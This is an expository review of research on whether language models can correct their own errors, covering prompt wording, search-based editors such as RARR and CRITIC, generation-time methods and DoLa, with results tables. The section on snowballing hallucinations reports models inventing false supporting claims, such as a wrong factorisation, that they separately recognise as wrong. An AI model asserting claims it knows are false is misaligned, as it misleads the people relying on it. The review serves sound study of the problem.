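In their tests on CommonSenseQA, higher temperatures made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but had little effect on GPT-4's. They attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's tendency to give its verdict before its reasons when reviewing an answer, whereas GPT-4 gave its reasons first.

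They then set the temperature to zero and compared three sets of prompts on six tests, mostly of reasoning. The first set came from Huang and colleagues and told the model to find problems. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided those words and asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
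|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |

These results suggest that the wording caused most of the large losses. But they give little support to the claim in the paper's title, since the neutral prompts raised average accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

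Wording and temperature do not explain all of the sceptics' results either. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 70B at temperature zero, using three prompts with more balanced wording, and every score still fell after revision. GPT-4 Turbo's arithmetic score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200, when it was asked to verify its answer and explain. Liu and colleagues tested the same version of the model and found a rise from 94.5% to 95.0%, so the two teams hardly disagree about this case. Llama-2's score, however, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds with the same prompt.

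Part of the remaining gain may come from reasoning that the first prompt could have requested. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning. A review that gave reasons before a verdict raised the score to 75.92%, but asking for an explanation with the first answer also produced 75.92%.

Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for some of the Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on school arithmetic. But the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 85.2% before any revision. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at simple arithmetic, so its first answers probably had some other fault, such as the wrong format.

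### Gains on newer models

The benchmark by Tie and colleagues is more favourable to self-correction, and its gains from Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification are larger than those from neutral prompts. Its results for RCI and Reflexion, which had relied on oracle feedback, are closer to what the sceptics would expect. RCI changed average accuracy by between −5.3 and +5.9 points across seven tests. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy on five of six tests, including a fall from 86.5% to 67.6% on school arithmetic.

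In Tie and colleagues' measurements across three tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right. This may help explain why the largest gains came on the hardest tests.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on tasks they expected to suit revision. The models ran at temperature zero and received no outside feedback. One task used true-or-false logic puzzles like those of Saunders and colleagues. One example puzzle has 19 variables and 40 clauses.

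Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table compares the two tasks, with fix and break rates calculated from the shares of all questions that Stav and colleagues report.

| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after | Fix rate on the exam | Break rate on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
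| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On the logic puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

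The exam scores also rose, but the models were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini Pro corrected 17 wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones among 161 scored questions (10.6% and 9.3%). The other four models spoiled more than half of their right answers, and their scores rose only because they had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku began with 22 right answers out of 200, lost 17 of them and gained 22 new ones, which looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes.

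The prompts may also account for some of the gains in this study. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task. But on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the first prompt required a short answer, while the final revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. On the logic puzzles, only the revision prompt included an instruction to go through every clause. The first and revision prompts for the exams differed less, since both called for step-by-step reasoning.

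### Why easy checking matters

Stav and colleagues also tested whether revision helps more when answers are easier to check. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 1 to 100 on how easily someone could verify an answer without outside information. They then compared each task's average rating with its average gain from revision across the five models.

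The rank correlation between how easy a task was to check and how much it gained was 0.65. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and a value near 0 would mean they were unrelated. Sorting words was rated 74 for ease of checking and gained 7.9 points. SportQA, a set of questions about sport, was rated 17 and lost 2.5 points, and recommending films was rated 8 and lost 4.3.

Ease of checking only partly explains the gains. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns what. These puzzles were rated only 36 for ease of checking but 97 for the amount of reasoning they require. Across all 23 tasks, the correlation between gain and the amount of reasoning required was 0.54. The requirement to keep the first answer short may have contributed, because tasks that need a lot of working would benefit most from a second prompt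 that allows it.

The correlation with ease of checking was also weaker for most individual models, ranging from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku. The 0.65 figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 23 tasks and on ratings from other models. But the pattern fits both the low break rate on the logic puzzles and the exceptions Kamoi and colleagues identified two years earlier.

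### How much of the sceptical case survives

The broad claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds. Mistral Large nearly doubled its score on the logic puzzles without outside feedback. A better first prompt might have produced some of that gain, but the low break rate suggests that the model could usually recognise a correct solution. It did not give the right answer at first because finding a solution to these puzzles is much harder than checking one.

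The sceptics' criticisms of method have held up better. Those who replied did not dispute the point about oracle feedback, and several reported gains are still hard to interpret because the first prompt and the revision prompt differed.

It is also largely unknown whether revision does better than voting when both use the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues, Tie and colleagues, and Stav and colleagues all report gains over a first answer, but none of their main results compares revision with a vote among the same number of responses. On one set of mathematics problems, Tie and colleagues found that Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 tokens per problem and scored 75.0%, while a plain answer used about 800 and scored 68.5%. Extra length alone does not seem to explain the gain, since step-by-step reasoning used about 1,800 tokens and scored only 69.5%. But 2,000 tokens is enough for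 two or three plain answers, and a vote among them might have scored as well as the revision.

### What this means for facts

The logic puzzles contain everything a model needs to check its answer, whereas most factual questions, such as the one about Afonso II's mother, do not. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger for facts than for the reasoning problems on which its supporters mostly tested it.

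There is little direct evidence on whether self-correction fixes factual errors. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HotpotQA, where the models had to combine facts from memory, and neither improved after reviewing its answers. Liu and colleagues report gains on HotpotQA for all four models they tested, including a rise from 31% to 47% for GPT-3.5. But their GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% before revision, compared with 49% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The teams probably ran or scored the test differently, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting facts.

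Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, give a clearer example of revision helping with facts. They asked six models questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, then had the models review their previous answers up to five times. The prompts did not suggest that those answers were wrong. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy rose in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. When the models chose from a list, they seldom changed a wrong choice.

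Revision may work unusually well on questions about misconceptions. The training data probably contains both the popular error and its correction, so a second attempt can produce the correction. The model has much less to draw on when the question is about a birthday that appeared only once in that data.

Revision can also help with lists of facts, because the model can break a list into easier questions, as Chain-of-Verification does. The model cannot break down a question about one isolated fact this way, so it can only answer again from the same knowledge.

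## The view that outside evidence makes correction work

A model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday cannot find it by reviewing its answer, but a web page might contain it. Many researchers therefore think correction works when it uses information the model lacked when it wrote the answer, such as a search result or the output of a program.

Even sceptics such as Kamoi and colleagues accept that outside evidence makes correction work when the feedback is reliable. But a search engine is much less reliable than an answer key. It may return the wrong page, and even if it returns the right one, the model may misread it or keep its original answer.

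### RARR: searching after the draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system for checking a finished text against the web. The text can come from any model. PaLM, a large language model from Google, does most of the checking, in four steps:

1. **Ask.** PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about the details that need support. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
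2. **Search.** The system sends each question to Google, splits the top five pages into passages of four sentences, and keeps the passage most relevant to the question.
3. **Test for disagreement.** PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then judges whether they match.
4. **Edit.** If they don't match, PaLM identifies the words that are wrong and changes as little else as possible. The system rejects very large edits.

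The system repeats the last two steps for each passage, then attaches up to five passages to the revised text as evidence. Chain-of-Verification, published a year later, also asks questions about a draft, but its model answers them from memory.

The wording of the questions affects what the search finds. One draft said California produces more peaches than Georgia, the "Peach State". When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the search query, they found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article saying South Carolina had overtaken California.

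### A false date, step by step

One draft in the RARR experiments was about India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed the pay of government employees. The draft correctly named the chairman and the year the commission began, 2014, but wrongly gave 2016 as the year of its report.

A suitable question would be "When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report?" RARR found a passage that dated the report to 19 November 2015. The draft implied 2016, so the system changed the year and left the other words alone.

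A worse passage would have changed the result. If the passage had wrongly said 2017, the same steps would have replaced one false date with another and attached a source to it. If it had repeated the draft's false date of 2016, the test would have found no disagreement, and the date would have stayed, with a source that appeared to support it. If the search had found nothing about the date, there would have been no disagreement to trigger an edit, so 2016 would probably have stayed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it cannot support, including some hallucinations.

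An accurate passage can also cause a bad edit. Another draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV.

### What RARR achieved

Human annotators judged what share of each draft's sentences the retrieved passages fully supported, before and after editing. They also judged whether the edited text kept the draft's intent. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that received the same passages. Each row covers 150 drafts.

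| Type of draft | Supported before | Supported after RARR | Supported after EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning about facts | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

EFEC's larger gains came partly from deleting content. It reduced the pay commission draft to one sentence saying the commission was created in 2014. This removed the false date, but also the chairman's name and any mention of the report. RARR kept the draft's content and replaced the error.

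Even after RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences in each group lacked full support, although some of them were probably true. A supported sentence can still be false if its source is wrong or out of date, which is why Gao and colleagues avoid calling their method fact-checking.

The RARR researchers came closer to measuring truth by having PaLM extract a short answer from each revised text and comparing it with the known answer. RARR's edits raised accuracy on the factual questions by roughly 5%. On the yes/no questions that required reasoning, accuracy fell slightly with every editor they tested. One draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

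Gao and colleagues tested RARR without its check for disagreement but not without search, so the experiments do not show how it would have performed without search. With the check removed, the editor revised the draft after reading every passage, and the automatic support score for factual answers after editing fell from 54.9% to 50.6%. In one case, the editor wrote that ships' ballast water had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, because a passage had described ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general.

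### CRITIC, with and without its tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared the same procedure with and without outside information. In their method, the model answers a question and is then prompted to identify any problems with its answer. While writing its critique, it can send queries to Google and read up to 400 characters from the top page. It then writes a new answer based on the critique. The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the answer stays the same.

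For mathematics, the model writes a program instead of a direct answer. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the result or an error message, and the model revises the program if it finds a problem.

In the version without search, the model wrote the evidence itself, using the same prompts. In the version without the interpreter, it revised its programs without seeing the results of running them. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The first three tests are about facts, and GSM8K tests reasoning errors.

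| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool | Vote among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 52.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | not reported |

Search produced most of the improvement on the factual tests. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, the average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the gain was 5.6 points with search and essentially zero without. On TriviaQA, however, choosing the most common of ten answers ChatGPT gave without search worked as well as revision with search, perhaps because the model could already answer most of the questions.

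On arithmetic, by contrast, ChatGPT gained 4.5 points without the interpreter and only 1.2 more with it. A search result can contain the missing fact, but an interpreter only runs the program the model wrote. If the model has misread the problem, the program may run without errors and return a plausible but wrong number.

Gou and colleagues' breakdown of errors fits this explanation. With the interpreter, ChatGPT fixed 57% of the programs that gave unreasonable results, such as a negative number where none made sense, but only 27% of those with mistakes in the reasoning itself. Overall, the fix rate was 32.2% and the break rate was 4.3%. At the model's starting accuracy, a fix rate of about 11% would have broken even.

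Gou and colleagues also examined a sample of failures on HotpotQA by hand. Hallucinations made up 36% of the failures among first answers but 7% of those after revision with search. Refusals to answer rose from 2% of failures to 12%, so the model probably avoided some false statements by refusing to answer. In another 10% of the failures after revision, the first answer had been right. Nearly half were not clear mistakes, because the reference answer was wrong, outdated or too narrow.

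### Four points of failure

A system corrects a false claim only if it checks the claim, finds relevant evidence, reads that evidence correctly and makes the edit. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system would correct about 66% of false claims.

- **The claim is not checked.** Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts and found that RARR's questions covered every aspect of the text in just over 80% of them. The rest contained at least one detail that no question addressed.
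- **The search misses.** RARR's search worked best for specific people, films and events. It did poorly on general claims such as "Video games require electricity", because few pages bother to state something so obvious.
- **The evidence is misread.** The MeTV edit is an example. The page concerned the right series, but the model treated a channel showing reruns as the original broadcaster.
- **The edit is not made.** The model has correct feedback but repeats its answer or makes a different mistake.

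A final score does not show which of these failures occurred, although they need different remedies. A better search engine does not help if the system never generates a question about the claim, nor do more questions help if the model does not use the answers.

### When models receive correct feedback and stay wrong

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the last point of failure using a critic, GPT-4.1 mini, that had access to the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. When a model got a problem wrong, the critic explained the mistake, and a filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model could then try again, with up to ten rounds in total.

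This is oracle feedback, so accuracy could not fall. The team tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on nine sets of problems. Most involved mathematics, science or exam questions, but TriviaQA and PopQA tested factual knowledge.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. All the models then levelled off below their target accuracy, the score they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that target.

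The team used o4-mini to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten rounds. On TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed 72% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback and 25% to poor feedback. On AIME, it attributed all of them to Claude. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. These figures cover only the errors that remained, so they do not measure how often Claude failed to use good feedback overall.

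The behaviour on multiple-choice questions is harder to explain, because a model with ten attempts could find the answer by elimination. Yet models often kept returning to one or two options after being told they were wrong.

The team could not explain this resistance. It was not clearly related to how confident the model was, how many reasoning steps the problem needed, or how well known the people and things in the question were. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the outputs more random helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but scores still fell short of the target.

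These results probably exaggerate the problem a search-based system would face on factual questions. The filter hid the answer, so a model that did not know a fact had to work it out from hints. In the pay commission example, the passage stated the date, so the model only had to copy it.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed any doubt about the quality of the feedback by setting tasks that a simple program could check, such as writing a text with an exact number of words, placing given words in certain positions, or avoiding forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault. For a text of the wrong length, it gave the exact number of words to add or delete. Each of 19 models received 480 tasks of each type and could revise its draft up to eight times.

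| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B did better on average than the much larger Qwen3 32B, so size alone does not explain the differences. When Llama and three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher, so better first drafts do not explain the differences either.

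In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the type of task, the model produced an exact copy of one of its earlier drafts. For Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, deleting the earlier conversation made an immediate repeat much less likely, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

In these tasks, the strongest models of 2026 can almost always carry out an explicit correction, while many smaller ones cannot. The tasks involve no factual or reasoning errors, and they do not show whether a strong model will accept a true correction that contradicts something it learned in training.

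### How much error remains when models can search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims when they can search the web. The test has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and computer code. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

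For law, medicine and research, an automated judge extracts claims from the replies, finds the cited sources and reads their full text where possible. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist, its details are wrong, or it does not support the claim. For code, the judge marks the whole reply as a hallucination if the reply contains a package or function that does not exist.

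The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
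| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law and Claude's in code.

Without search, the model had to cite sources from memory, and a true statement with a wrong or unsuitable citation still counted as a hallucination. Claude's 60% rate without search is therefore not the share of its statements that were false. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of more than 120 claims, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched the human verdict 88% of the time.

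Search was much better at preventing invented sources than false descriptions of real ones. On the questions about research papers, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Fan and colleagues partly blame limited access to documents. Many papers were available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might find the right paper but be unable to check its details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, which may explain some of the difference between them.

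In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Correcting a reply before the next question might prevent further errors, but the experiment included no revision step. The models could search while preparing their replies, and HalluHard measures the errors that remained.

### When searching first is enough

Kamoi and colleagues objected that a system which searches only when it revises could have searched before first answering. Gou and colleagues used the same search tool to compare searching during revision with ReAct, an earlier method in which the model searches while working out its first answer. The table gives ChatGPT's scores.

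| Test | Memory only | Search first (ReAct) | Memory, then CRITIC | Search first, then CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 52.0% | 62.0% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 63.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 39.1% | 40.3% | 37.9% |

Answering from memory and checking afterwards did better than searching first on all three tests. Searching first lowered the TriviaQA score by nine points, probably because the short extracts from web pages led ChatGPT to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly from memory. Much of the later gain from CRITIC came from recovering those points.

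Newer models make much better use of search. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so a later revision would have very few errors left to correct. Searching first also helps with recent facts. In an experiment that Huang reviews, adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy by 47 points on questions that included changing facts and false premises.

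Retrieving evidence before writing makes later correction largely unnecessary for questions about a single well-documented fact concerning a named person or event. The first answer will usually be right if the search finds the right page, and repeating the same search afterward is unlikely to help if it doesn't.

For longer answers, a system cannot identify in advance every fact it will need. A request for a biography does not mention each job and date that the model will include, but a finished draft does, and each one can become a search query. Some systems instead search in the middle of a sentence, and developers can also use search results as a reward in training. Checking a finished draft has the advantage of working on text from any source, including a model without web access.

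Correcting an answer afterwards is also useful when a model has found a good source but described it wrongly, as often happened in HalluHard. The checker then only has to compare the claim with the cited page. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and fuller reading of the sources to reduce these errors, but they did not test this.

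## The view that errors should be stopped while the text is being written

Supporters of generation-time correction want to catch the first error before the model builds on it. Each new token depends on the text so far, so one false statement can make others more likely before the draft is finished.

### How one error leads to another

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models make false statements to support earlier ones. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

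- **Prime numbers.** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer was always yes.
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was always no.
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The answer was always no.

The questions about primes and flights test reasoning, while those about senators test factual knowledge. In each set, a model that gave the wrong answer needed a specific false claim to support it, such as a pair of factors or a senator's name. The team could then ask the model about that claim in a new conversation.

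Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, but ChatGPT averaged 40% correct and GPT-4 only 17%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and when asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. In another case, it named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately where Hale had studied, it correctly answered Bowdoin.

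ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of these claims therefore did not come from a lack of knowledge. However, the percentages cover only false claims, so they do not show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the models chose "yes" or "no" before doing the work, then wrote an explanation to match. Telling them to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, in about 95% of cases it made false claims that it could separately recognise as wrong.

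Reasoning models now reason before they answer, so a hasty "yes" or "no" is probably less of a problem than it was in 2023. But a model cannot work out every fact in a biography or an article before it starts writing. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for snowballing in this kind of text by asking GPT-3.5 for articles on 150 topics and checking the first five sentences of each. A sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier one was false.

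This pattern does not prove that the first error caused the later ones, since a model that knows little about a topic will make more mistakes throughout the article. Varshney and colleagues chose topics with long Wikipedia pages to avoid obscure ones, but the model may still have known some topics much better than others.

### Repairing each sentence before writing the next

Varshney and colleagues also built a system that checks each sentence as soon as the model has written it. Their example is an article about the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler:

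1. **Write.** The model writes one sentence, which gives Mahler's birthplace as Jupiter, Florida.
2. **Find the key phrases.** The model lists the phrases that need checking, such as "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
3. **Measure confidence.** The system scores each phrase by its least probable token and selects the phrases with low scores.
4. **Check.** The model writes a question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?", and answers it using results from a web search.
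5. **Repair.** If the check fails, the model uses the search results to correct the sentence. It changes the birthplace to Austin, Texas, then writes the next sentence with the corrected one in view.

The system uses the lowest token probability because an average can hide a low one. When naming the president, for example, a model may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", it will give "Biden" a very high one, which raises the average.

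This procedure cut the share of false sentences in GPT-3.5's articles from 47.5% to 14.5%. In a small test on ten topics, the share for Vicuna-13B, an openly available model, fell from 56% to 18%. The researchers judged the sentences themselves, using web searches.

When the system checked every key phrase, it caught 88% of the false ones with search but only 46% when the model answered the questions from memory. It also flagged nearly half of the true sentences, but this did little harm because the repair step made only 3.1% of the wrongly flagged sentences false. The repair step fixed 57.6% of the false sentences that were flagged.

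The system caught 86% of false sentences. By a rough estimate, if it had only repaired each sentence separately, at the rates above, about 25% of all sentences would still have been false. The reported 14.5% is much lower, which is consistent with early repairs preventing later errors. But this is not a direct comparison with repairing finished articles, and other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

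Some repairs made a sentence true but no longer about the subject of the article. For example, in an article about "Harry S. Kennedy", the model wrote that he was the 35th president of the United States, and the system changed the name to John F. Kennedy.

### Searching when the next sentence looks uncertain

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which uses token probabilities to decide when to search. The model first drafts its next sentence. If every token's probability is above a set threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise, the system searches for evidence and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

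FLARE also uses the temporary sentence to form its search query. Suppose the sentence reads "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence could return misleading pages about Biden and Pennsylvania, so FLARE removes the uncertain words or replaces the sentence with a neutral question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

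The main test used GPT-3.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from Wikipedia. The model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly without search, 39.4% with one search at the start, and 51.0% with FLARE.

Most of the gain over a single search seems to have come from better queries. When the system searched before every sentence, it scored 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with a temporary draft of the next sentence. Removing uncertain words from the query accounted for most of the remaining gain.

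Probability was still useful for deciding when not to search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for more than about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require everyday knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell when the system searched for more than half of sentences. A single search at the start also lowered the StrategyQA score, from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%.

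FLARE gave no significant gain on two other datasets. One contained short conversational replies, which rarely need several separate facts. The other contained open-ended questions that required long answers, and a single search did not help there either.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to search instead of setting a probability threshold. They added special tokens to its vocabulary for it to use as labels. Before each sentence, the model writes a label for whether to search. If it searches, it labels each passage as relevant or irrelevant, writes a sentence based on the passage, and labels that sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the passage. It also rates the usefulness of the response from 1 to 5.

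The team had GPT-4 write between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type of label. They trained a separate critic on these examples, and the critic labeled a larger collection of texts. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which still used Self-RAG as a strong baseline, reports that this collection contained more than 150,000 examples. The main model learned to predict the labels along with the text, so it no longer needed the critic when answering questions.

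### Choosing among several continuations

Self-RAG also writes several versions of the next sentence, each based on a different passage, and ranks them. Each version's score is its probability plus a weighted sum of the model's grades for relevance, support and usefulness. Developers can give support more weight for factual tasks or less for creative writing.

RARR's search dated the report of India's 7th Central Pay Commission to 2015. Suppose the model writes one version that dates the report to 2016, with a probability of 0.6, and another that dates it to 2015, with a probability of 0.5. It then gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.2 for the first version and 0.9 for the second. If support is the only criterion and has a weight of 1, the totals are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The model keeps the 2015 version, although the 2016 version had the higher initial probability.

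Self-RAG models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better than ChatGPT with search on four of six tasks. This comparison tests the whole system, including the extra training, so it does not show how much the ranking contributed.

Ranking can help only if at least one candidate is right and the grades identify it. If each of five independent candidates has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 83%. But candidates from one model are seldom independent. If the model has learned a false fact, all five may repeat it. Self-RAG gets more varied candidates by basing each on a different passage, but the support grade only compares a sentence with its passage, so a sentence that accurately repeats a false passage can get the highest grade.

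Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping several partial answers could also reduce snowballing. If one answer starts with "no" and another starts with the reasoning, the second may be more probable overall. They could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not support the necessary search method.

### Changing which word comes next

Other methods change the model's choice of words directly, without search. They assume that the model contains the right information but is about to write something else.

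*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions from different layers of a model. A model processes text through a stack of layers and normally uses only the last one to predict the next token, but researchers can also read a prediction from an earlier layer. Chuang and colleagues found that predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settle by the middle layers, while those for names and dates often keep changing until near the end. They infer that the later layers add factual knowledge, and they designed DoLa to amplify what those layers add.

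For each candidate *x*, DoLa calculates

score(*x*) = log(*q*_late(*x*) / *q*_early(*x*)),

where *q*_late is the candidate's probability at the last layer and *q*_early is its probability at an earlier one. At each step, the method chooses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It also excludes any candidate whose late probability is less than a tenth of the highest late probability. It then converts the scores of the remaining candidates into probabilities, which are proportional to the ratio inside the logarithm.

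Suppose the model must name the capital of Washington State. The probabilities below are invented, and each city counts as one token.

| Candidate | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | DoLa's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 17% |
| Olympia | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 | 83% |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.03 | 30 | excluded |

The last layer alone would choose Seattle. DoLa chooses Olympia, the right answer, because its probability rose fivefold between the layers while Seattle's stayed the same. DoLa would have chosen Tacoma, which has the largest ratio, but Tacoma's probability in the last layer is below the cut-off of 0.05.

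The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each answer is rated on whether it is truthful and whether it is informative, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The table gives the results for four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA model, with and without DoLa.

| Model | Truthful | "I have no comment" | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
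| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

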